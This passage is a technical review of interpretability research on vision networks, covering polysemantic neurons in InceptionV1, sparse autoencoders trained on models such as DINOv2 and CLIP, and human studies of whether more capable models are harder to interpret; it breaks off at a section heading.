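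The neuron's inputs could provide a second test. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates a polysemantic neuron into purer features by finding the circuit behind each one. If 4e:55 detects a V, much of its response to both cats and cars should come from the same shape detectors in earlier layers. A common shape is less likely if its response to cats comes from eye and whisker detectors and its response to cars comes from headlight detectors.

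### Did the network hide a car among dogs?

According to Cammarata, the supposed dog neurons in the car-to-dog circuit detect something that front-facing dogs and cars share. Leiphone describes them as neurons for symmetrical objects that face the camera. Visualisations showed dogs because ImageNet has many more pictures of dogs than of cars. A car seen from the front also activates these neurons, which feed into later circuits for both cars and dogs.

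Superposition would require a later neuron to recover the car from the dog neurons. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of two dog neurons, while a dog of any one breed adds 1 to only one of them. A later neuron with a weight of 1 from each and a bias of −1 would output 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 combines the dog neurons this way, so the network was not using them to store the car.

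This is a strong objection to the original reading, because a feature that no later neuron can recover is not usefully stored. In both readings, though, later car circuits take input from neurons that also respond to dogs. The readings differ on whether that input means "car" or "facing the camera".

Switching these neurons off (ablation) could help decide between the two explanations. If they signal that an object faces the camera, the network should get worse at recognising dogs and cars seen from the front, but hardly any worse at recognising cars seen from the side. If they store a car feature, the network should get worse at recognising cars from every angle at which the car neuron in layer 4c responds.

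Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example. A single circuit is little evidence for a general rule about networks, even if the original reading was right. But reinterpreting that circuit does not explain other polysemantic neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders can split some neurons in the network's early layers into narrower features.

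### Neurons that grow branches

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one feature and extends to related ones during training, and those can lead to further related features in the same way.

In an example from Leiphone, a neuron might start by detecting yellow rapeseed flowers, then extend to other yellow things, round objects, dogs photographed in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only that the neuron responds to rapeseed flowers and broccoli would think it was polysemantic.

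A chain like this could explain almost anything, because people can connect any two objects with enough steps. The theory is more informative if it also predicts that the neuron will respond to the links in the middle of a chain before it responds to the far end. Under superposition, a neuron that responds to rapeseed flowers could start responding to broccoli without responding to anything in between, as long as the two rarely appeared together. Researchers can check the order by saving a network's weights at regular intervals during training and testing each saved version.

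Even if every chain is real, someone still cannot tell from the neuron's response whether the picture contains flowers or broccoli. But a chain would make the neuron's other responses easier to guess.

### A cleaner InceptionV1

The original team could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata thinks the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made them look even harder to interpret than they were. He retrained the network with the same training data and model size, but added changes that engineers have since introduced to help deep networks learn. In this version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable.

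The changes were extensive. DeepTech identifies the new design as ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that has residual connections, the same kind of shortcuts as ResNet50. InceptionV1 has none, so any information a later layer needs must pass through the neurons of every layer before it. A neuron that detects dogs might also have to carry information about cars. Shortcuts could carry that information instead, as they seem to do for the simplest features in ResNet50.

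Residual connections alone don't seem to be enough, because the network that Mu and Andreas studied also had them. Either the other changes in ConvNeXt matter, or Mu and Andreas missed a common property in many of their 40 polysemantic neurons.

How clean the new network is also depends on how people judge a neuron. Leiphone reports that visualisations made with the adjusted method made the neurons readable. "Easily interpretable" is a looser standard than being able to predict a neuron's response to new pictures, which Borowski and colleagues tested. Cammarata, discussing similar percentages for language models, warns that the exact figure depends on how weak a response one counts and what one regards as "one thing". He thinks such scores show only roughly how clean a network is. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions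 of neurons more formally, but in language models.

But better tools cannot explain the whole improvement. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so the new architecture seems to make a difference, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

### What happens when a network has less room?

The two explanations predict different things about a network that runs short of neurons:

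| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Features that are rarely active together, related or not | Features that look alike or have a chain of links between them |
| Effect of removing neurons | More unrelated mixtures, if the features are rare enough | Broader versions of the same concepts |
| Differences between similar classes | Kept in overlapping directions that mix unrelated features | Lost, or kept in combinations of broad concepts, such as "car" and "long" |

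Cammarata trained versions of his network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This fits his prediction better than the idea that a shortage of neurons makes a network combine cars with something unrelated in one neuron.

In a more extreme test on the original design, he reduced layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connections bypass this layer, so everything the later layers received had to pass through those ten neurons. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular orientations, and two others responded to round shapes.

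This counts against the simple version of superposition, in which a network mixes unrelated features whenever it runs out of neurons. It is a weaker test of the toy model's version, which requires far fewer features to be active at once than there are neurons. A patch of a photograph can contain several edges, textures and colours, so ten neurons may be too few to meet that condition. When features were often active together, the toy network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, much like a layer that keeps broad curve detectors and loses the finer ones.

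Later layers are a better place to look for superposition because their features are rarer. Each ImageNet class accounts for about one in a thousand training pictures, and few pictures contain objects from many classes. The smaller versions of the whole network are therefore more useful evidence for Cammarata than the ten-neuron layer is.

It would also help to know how well the small networks distinguish similar classes. If a network has one neuron for all cars but can still tell a sports car from a minivan, the information that separates them must be in other neurons. If researchers could find that information in neurons for "low" and "tall", this would support Cammarata's view. If they could recover it only from a mixture of neurons for dogs, mushrooms and furniture, this would look much more like superposition.

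Two architectures with the same number of weights can have different numbers of neurons, depending on how their layers connect. Since superposition is a response to a shortage of neurons, a fair comparison between InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt has to account for both numbers.

Features might also overlap somewhere other than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. She expects transformers to have something like superposition in the running total that their blocks add to, but not in the neurons inside the blocks. ConvNeXt's shortcuts also create a running total. If her argument applies there, features could overlap in the running total but not in the neurons, and counting interpretable neurons would not reveal that overlap. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post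 claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata acknowledges open questions about how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Does the clean network explain the original one?

The retrained network is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size trained on ImageNet can have a readable last layer. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons, slightly more than the number of classes, so there were enough for each class to have its own.

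But removing polysemantic neurons by adding shortcuts doesn't necessarily show what caused them. A network can be accurate without these neurons even if they saved space in the original InceptionV1. Someone who believes in superposition could say that the shortcuts eased the shortage of space, so the new network needed less overlap between its features. Cammarata's claim that the old layers overflowed also implies a shortage, so the disagreement is about how the network responded to it.

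Evidence about that has to come from the original architecture. Cammarata retrained it too and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He reports that they were expanding to respond to related things, not combining unrelated ones. This evidence is more relevant than that from the clean ConvNeXt because these neurons were messy and he could watch them form. But a retrained copy starts from different random weights and won't have the same 4e:55, so its history can't replace tests on the original neuron.

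It is also easy to judge that two features are neighbours after seeing the result. A stricter test would choose neurons at random from many training runs, show people what each one responded to early in training, and ask them to pick its later responses from a list that also contained other neurons' responses. If neurons grow as Cammarata describes, people should choose correctly more often than chance, including for neurons that end up looking polysemantic.

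## What do sparse autoencoders find that single neurons do not show?

Researchers who study neurons one at a time will miss a feature that the network spreads over several of them. They can look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction across many neurons. Cammarata thinks that most neurons need no untangling. If he is right, these dictionaries should add little to a careful study of the neurons.

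### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

Let $x$ be the list of a layer's activations at one position in a picture. The encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$, which has one number for each dictionary entry, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each entry $d_j$ by its number $z_j$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

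$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a grid of weights and the two $b$ terms are lists of biases. Training adjusts all of these, and the dictionary, to lower the average of

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The entries usually have a fixed length, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the entries longer and the code smaller.

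For example, take a layer with two neurons that detect curves at different orientations. The dictionary has three entries of length 1, which are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the decoder's biases are zero. The encoder computes

$$z_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad z_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - 2x_1), \quad z_3 = \max(0,\, 2.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 - 12.5)$$

| Curve in the picture | Activations $x$ | Code $z$ | Reconstruction |
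|---|---|---|---|
| At the first neuron's orientation | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| At the second neuron's orientation | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| In between | (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) |

The code (3, 4, 0) would reconstruct the in-between curve just as well, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ its penalty would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. Only the penalty favours the single in-between feature over a mixture of the two neurons, so the method depends on the assumption that the shorter description is closer to what the network does.

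The penalty also pushes the autoencoder slightly away from a perfect reconstruction. Lowering the 5 in the last code to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep only the $K$ largest numbers in each code.

### Curve detectors between the curve detectors

The ten curve neurons in InceptionV1's layer 3b leave gaps between their preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, using 5 billion activations from ImageNet pictures. The layer 3b dictionary had eight entries for every neuron it covered. Gorton tested the entries with drawn curves, as the original team had tested the neurons. Some entries closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps.

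These extra detectors resemble the third entry in the toy dictionary. They might be features that later layers use as units, or a convenient way to describe two neighbouring neurons that are active together. We cannot tell which from the drawn curves, because they show what activates an entry and not what later layers do with it.

The dictionaries also split some neurons that had looked polysemantic. Neuron 359 in layer 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The three main dictionary entries for this neuron were a detector for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this double detector was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the double detector's strongest response shrank and those of the single detectors grew. A stronger penalty should have this effect if each curve also activates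 neurons of its own, because a single detector can then describe the whole response to its curve, while a double detector would need a second entry to cover those other neurons.

Olah's team had been unable to categorise one neuron in the second layer. Sparse autoencoders split it into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex stripes. They also split a boundary neuron in layer 3b, which preferred fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton looked at pictures from across each dictionary entry's activation range, not just the few that activated it most strongly.

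Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and gives examples rather than a count of how many neurons split cleanly. To save computation, the main experiments in layers 3a and 3b covered filters of only one size. When Gorton later included every filter in 3b, many features turned out to be spread across filters of different sizes, so the original dictionary could not represent them fully.

### Scoring directions against neurons

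In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a score to compare thousands of directions without asking people about each one. The score is the average visual similarity, as measured by another network, between the five pictures that activate a direction most.

They checked this similarity measure against existing human answers to the kind of two-picture task that Borowski and colleagues used, this time for neurons in a ResNet50. In early layers, the measure predicted people's choices with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was less accurate in later layers, so they limited their main comparison to an early layer with 256 neurons.

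Directions across several neurons scored higher for interpretability than single neurons. The best directions came from k-means, a much older method that sorts activations into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These scored higher than the directions from the sparse autoencoder. Adding two neurons' activations together made most pairs harder to interpret, though it made a good fraction easier. In recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, k-means directions again scored higher than individual recording sites.

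This is evidence that neurons are not always the easiest units to interpret, but nobody asked people to rate the new directions. K-means may have an advantage on this measure because it groups pictures that the network already treats as similar. More seriously, Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap between neurons and k-means directions in networks that had never been trained. A direction can therefore be easier to interpret than a neuron even if the network did not learn it.

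### Two runs, two dictionaries

Researchers who train the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data can get quite different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the difference by pairing each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other and averaging their similarity:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

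Here $d_i$ and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ are paired entries of length 1, and $\pi$ is the pairing that gives the highest average. Identical dictionaries score 1. TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures, produced dictionaries that scored 0.54 when only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, was changed. That score could mean that about half of the entries survived and the rest were new, or that every entry shifted. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect.

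Their remedy is to build every entry from real activations:

$$d_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\, c_k + \delta_i, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

The $c_k$ are 32,000 typical activations that k-means extracts from the data, and $\delta_i$ is a small correction. An archetypal autoencoder has to keep each entry close to an average of activations that pictures produce, whereas an ordinary one can place entries in any direction. On DINOv2 this raised stability to 0.93, and the dictionary still explained about 89% of the variation in activations. Older methods were about as stable but explained only 55% to 67%.

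A stable dictionary can still be wrong, because runs that all build their entries from the same typical activations will tend to agree whether or not the network uses those directions. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether the entries matched known objects. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave each dictionary one entry for every kind of object. The best entry for each object indicated its presence correctly 94% of the time with the archetypal method, compared with 81% for TopK. This is better evidence than stability alone, though a collage of separate objects is much simpler than a photograph.

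### What is in DINOv2's dictionary?

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used the stabilised method to build a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2. The model represents each patch of a picture with 768 numbers, and the dictionary reconstructs them from about eight active entries, explaining more than 88% of their variation. They then trained simple classifiers on DINOv2's output for several tasks and measured how much each entry contributed.

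For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important entries responded everywhere except on the object. In a picture of a rabbit, it was active on the patches around the rabbit but stopped responding when the researchers masked the animal, so it was not a background detector. The researchers call these entries "Elsewhere" concepts. A heat map of such an entry would make the classifier appear to rely on the grass, even though the entry depends on the rabbit.

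Tracing the outlines of objects relied on different entries, and the 50 most important all responded along edges and contours. DINOv2 had received no information about depth in training, but the researchers found entries it used for judging depth. Some responded to converging lines, some to shadows, and some to abrupt changes between fine detail and smoothness. The last kind closely resembled InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors.

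DINOv2 also has four registers, which are extra slots that don't correspond to any patch of the image. Hundreds of entries were active only in these registers. The researchers inspected some of them and found that they responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion.

These results are the best support for the claim that sparse autoencoders show something new, because few people would have thought to look for an "Elsewhere" feature. But the researchers compared the dictionary's entries with each other, not with DINOv2's neurons, so some neurons might show the same features.

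CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so a dictionary entry for "dog" should respond to both a picture of a dog and the word. But according to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on the space that CLIP's pictures and captions share found that most entries responded only to pictures or only to text. *Sparse CLIP* instead makes CLIP's own output sparse during training. The resulting features cover both pictures and text, and the model's performance remains competitive. This method needs no separate dictionary, but it requires training a new model, so it doesn't explain the CLIP that people already use.

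### Are straight directions enough?

A sparse autoencoder treats each feature as a direction along which the activation can grow without limit. In the underlying theory, these directions are nearly at right angles and only a few are active at once. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2 deviates from these assumptions. Three of the learned directions were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, were almost opposite. Many other pairs were more similar than random directions would be.

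The similarity between dictionary entries is weak evidence about DINOv2, because the stabilised method tends to produce similar entries. In its tests, *Archetypal SAE* reports an overlap score between entries of 0.97 for the stabilised dictionary and 0.73 for TopK.

Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 combines several mixtures instead. A patch of a rabbit might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, 70% "brown" and 30% "white" among colours, and "fluffy" among textures. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis:

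$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

Each group $i$ contains landmarks $a_{ij}$, such as the colours, and $S$ is the small set of groups that apply to the patch. The shares within a group add up to 1, so nothing can be more than 100% brown. Pushing an activation far enough in the "brown" direction therefore produces an activation that no picture causes. This could explain why strengthening a feature to control a model stops working past some point.

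The architecture partly supports this idea. Each attention operation computes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, and the layer adds several of these averages together. Fel and colleagues prove that the output of attention therefore has the proposed form. But DINOv2's activations also contain the output of its fully connected blocks, which the proof does not cover.

In a test on real pictures, straight lines between the activations of two patches quickly left the region that real activations occupy, while paths made of short steps between neighbouring activations stayed close to it. In another test, mixtures of only ten landmarks per picture reconstructed its patches at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. That comparison favours the mixtures, because the landmarks were fitted to each picture separately while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all pictures.

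The researchers call this evidence preliminary. If the hypothesis is true, different sets of landmarks can produce exactly the same activations, so nobody could recover the right set from one layer alone, though attention weights and earlier layers might help.

### Larger dictionaries are not always better

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and that choice changes the features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists several known faults of sparse autoencoders. In feature splitting, one concept breaks up into several entries, so "striped belly" might become one entry for stripes and one for bellies. In feature absorption, a general entry fails to respond to cases that specialised entries cover. For instance, a "bird" entry might not respond to penguins because a "penguin" entry already does.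 Concepts that often occur together can also merge into one entry.

To measure how well entries match human concepts, they trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 with 128 to 4,096 entries. For each concept that people had labelled, such as a colour or pattern on a bird, they chose up to three entries that together were active on the right pictures. They then used an image editor to change one thing at a time, for example turning a plain belly into a striped one. Their score is

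$$T = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the entries for the added concept are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed concept. If the "striped" entries always switch on and the "plain" entries always switch off, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2.

On CLIP's representations of birds, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 entries, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. In pictures of everyday scenes, the response usually declined beyond about 1,000 entries. An entry can match a label by responding to something that tends to accompany the concept, and a larger dictionary offers more chances for this to happen. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

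Their test may underrate large dictionaries. If a concept splits into ten useful entries, three of them cannot represent it fully. The test also counts only concepts that people have labelled, so an "Elsewhere" entry would score nothing.

### What a good reconstruction can miss

When a dictionary explains 88% of the variation, nobody knows which features are in the other 12%. Korznikov and colleagues studied this with artificial data in which they knew every feature. They packed 3,200 features into 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

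Almost all the features the sparse autoencoders recovered were common ones. This is a serious weakness, because superposition is most plausible for rare features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the method can work under favourable conditions. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variation.

A dictionary can reconstruct a network's activations well and still have entries that are hard to interpret. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three vision transformers, including DINOv2. The dictionaries explained 89% to 99% of the variation in activations. A language model then described each entry and used the description to predict the entry's activations on other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and actual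 activations never exceeded 0.43. The language model was given only captions of the pictures, so some of the failures may come from poor captions. The usual measures of quality also mostly did not agree with each other.

### Random networks can score well too

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote descriptions of the autoencoders' entries and tested them on new text. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. A high score therefore does not prove that an entry reflects something the network learned.

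In random networks, the entries tended to respond to one word or a few particular words, however deep the layer. In trained networks, they became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already contains simple, rare patterns, which a random network may pass on or amplify. Pictures also contain simple patterns, which might explain why Klindt and colleagues found readable directions in untrained vision networks.

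Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead, again on language models. They started with random dictionary entries and allowed each to move only a limited distance. These restricted dictionaries nearly matched fully trained ones on three measures:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
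| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training could still change the restricted entries, however, determining up to 36% of their squared length, because they only had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. When the researchers froze the entries completely, the explained variation fell from 85% to 58% in one design, and the score for changing facts also dropped. The researchers present the result as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

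Better tests can distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. One common measure hardly changed, and another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Their own measure, based on responses to edited pictures, fell almost to zero in both random conditions. The trained autoencoders therefore capture something about birds' markings and the objects in a scene. But simple classifiers trained on the labels detected the same concepts much better from CLIP's original output, so much of what CLIP represents about these concepts does not appear as separate autoencoder features.

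## Are more capable vision models easier or harder to understand?

InceptionV1 is the most closely studied vision network, but it is small and old. Current networks are more accurate, and many learned from far more pictures. If neurons became clearer as networks improved, the gap between our ability to train networks and our ability to explain them would shrink without any special effort. There was reason to hope for this, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's and so might rely on features that people recognise. Larger networks also have more neurons, so their features might not need to share neurons.

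### Nine networks and one guessing task

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million captioned pictures. Participants did the forced-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, studying examples and then picking which of two new photographs activates a neuron more. About 30 people judged each of 767 neurons. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

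People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. They did no better on any other network than on InceptionV1, and slightly worse on the newest designs, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it was unrelated to how well people predicted the neurons from photographs. When the examples were synthetic images, people did worse on the more accurate networks. Part of that decline may come from the method for generating the images, which researchers had mostly refined on InceptionV1.

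The 80% score also overstates how well people understood the neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with photographs just inside the extremes of each neuron's activation range, at the 99th percentile. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic images they fell almost to chance.

ConvNeXt's poor result is surprising because Cammarata reported that the last layer of his retrained network was readable. The two results can both be true, since the 2023 study sampled many layers of a network more than ten times as large. But they suggest that the ConvNeXt architecture alone does not make neurons clear.

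### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every neuron in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. It calculates the probability of a correct choice as

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

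Here $\Delta_+$ is how much more the correct photograph resembles the strongly activating examples than the weakly activating ones, and $\Delta_-$ is the same difference for the wrong photograph. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to human answers. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the wrong photograph has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.3 and $\Delta_-$ is −0.1, so the program gives the correct photograph the higher probability.

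The program's average scores for the nine networks correlated at 0.98 with the human scores. It also correctly predicted which untested neurons people would find easy or hard. The researchers then applied it to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest average score, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The clearest neurons were about equally clear in all the networks. The averages differed mostly because some networks had more neurons that were nearly impossible to predict.

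A single ResNet-50 showed a similar decline while training for 100 passes through ImageNet. Its score rose steeply during the first pass, then fell as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if features must share neurons when there are too few. However, wider layers are often deeper, and deeper layers generally scored higher too.

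### Passing the test by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in the forced-choice task. If the weakly activating examples include corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the neuron detects.

To measure the effect of this shortcut, they replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

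In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But as a share of the points available above each baseline, the two are nearly tied, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 (23 of 40) and 56.9% for ViT-B/32 (26.4 of 46.4). It is safer to conclude that a three-point difference in the original scores is weak evidence of which network is easier to understand.

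The automated score has the same weakness because its formula also compares each photograph with the weakly activating examples. Its ranking of 835 networks may partly reflect how often elimination works for each network.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that had no wrong photograph to eliminate, and compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled pictures, which is called supervised training. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn from large collections of data before anyone adapts them to particular tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with captions.

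The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's last layer. They chose one picture from each of 559 broad classes and, for each model, the three features that contributed most to classifying that picture. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps of where it was active. In the "where" task, they clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature. In the "what" task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

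A heat map of the new picture determined the score for each click. Let $p$ be the share of the map's pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and $m$ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-m}{1-m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a feature is active in one small area, perhaps 80% of the pixels are below average. Clicking on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the others then scores 0.75, and clicking on one with a higher value than 40% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this map would average 0.35. They would average 0.5 if half the pixels were below average. The scale therefore gives somewhat low scores to features that are active in small areas.

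The descriptions received two scores. Plausibility measures how well a description matches patches from the nine photographs. It is calculated using CLIP, and mismatched pairs average 0.19. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are. CLIP was also one of the models being tested, but six other scoring models gave broadly similar results.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
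|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Labels | Labels | Pictures | Pictures | Captions | Captions |
| "Where" score (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the "where" task and on both description scores. Larger size does not seem to explain the foundation models' lower scores, since ViT-B also did better than the smaller ViT-S on pointing and agreement. People's confidence was a poor guide, since they felt surest about DINOv2's features even though that model came last on pointing and agreement.

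### Capability or diffuse features?

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the interpretability scores and performance on any of three tasks. They conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability, even though the foundation models had unclear features and were better at classifying ImageNet pictures.

Six models are too few to support such a strong conclusion, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel by what it shows. Only the third task, deciding which parts of a picture belong to the same object, gave correlations close to zero. These results are consistent with a moderate tendency for better models to be harder to interpret, as is the correlation of −0.5 that Zimmermann,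 Klindt and Brendel found across 835 networks. Neither study supports the hope that models will become easier to interpret just by getting better.

The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity was in the picture. The researchers measured this from the heat maps as

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $x$ lists the values of the $n$ pixels, $\|x\|_1$ is their sum and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A map of four pixels scores 0 if all four are equally active, 0.59 if two are, and 1 if only one is. Across the six models, average concentration correlated at 0.91 with the "where" score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

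Colin and colleagues' explanation is that foundation models tend to mix local content with the surrounding scene. People can point to and name a feature that is active only on a dog's ear. If a feature is active across half the picture, they have to guess what the active parts have in common. The "Elsewhere" entries that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, which are active everywhere except on the object, would be especially hard to guess.

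The heat maps also determined the "where" scores, so part of that correlation could come from the method. But the agreement score is based only on comparing people's descriptions with each other, and it also rose with concentration.

DINOv3 offers some evidence that training can make a vision model easier to understand. Its designers included an objective that encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing. But people's descriptions were about equally plausible for the two models.

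The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. This agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three scores on one collection of human judgements, but on a second collection the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, did not predict interpretability. Neither did relying on the same parts of a picture as people do.

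Training with labels could explain both the categories and the clearer features. Supervised models are trained to sort pictures into classes that people defined, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without such classes. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of properties that vary together across their six models. A better test would be to train copies of one model, varying how strongly the training favours local features, and then measure how well people understand each copy's features.

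### Beyond the last layer and beyond guessing

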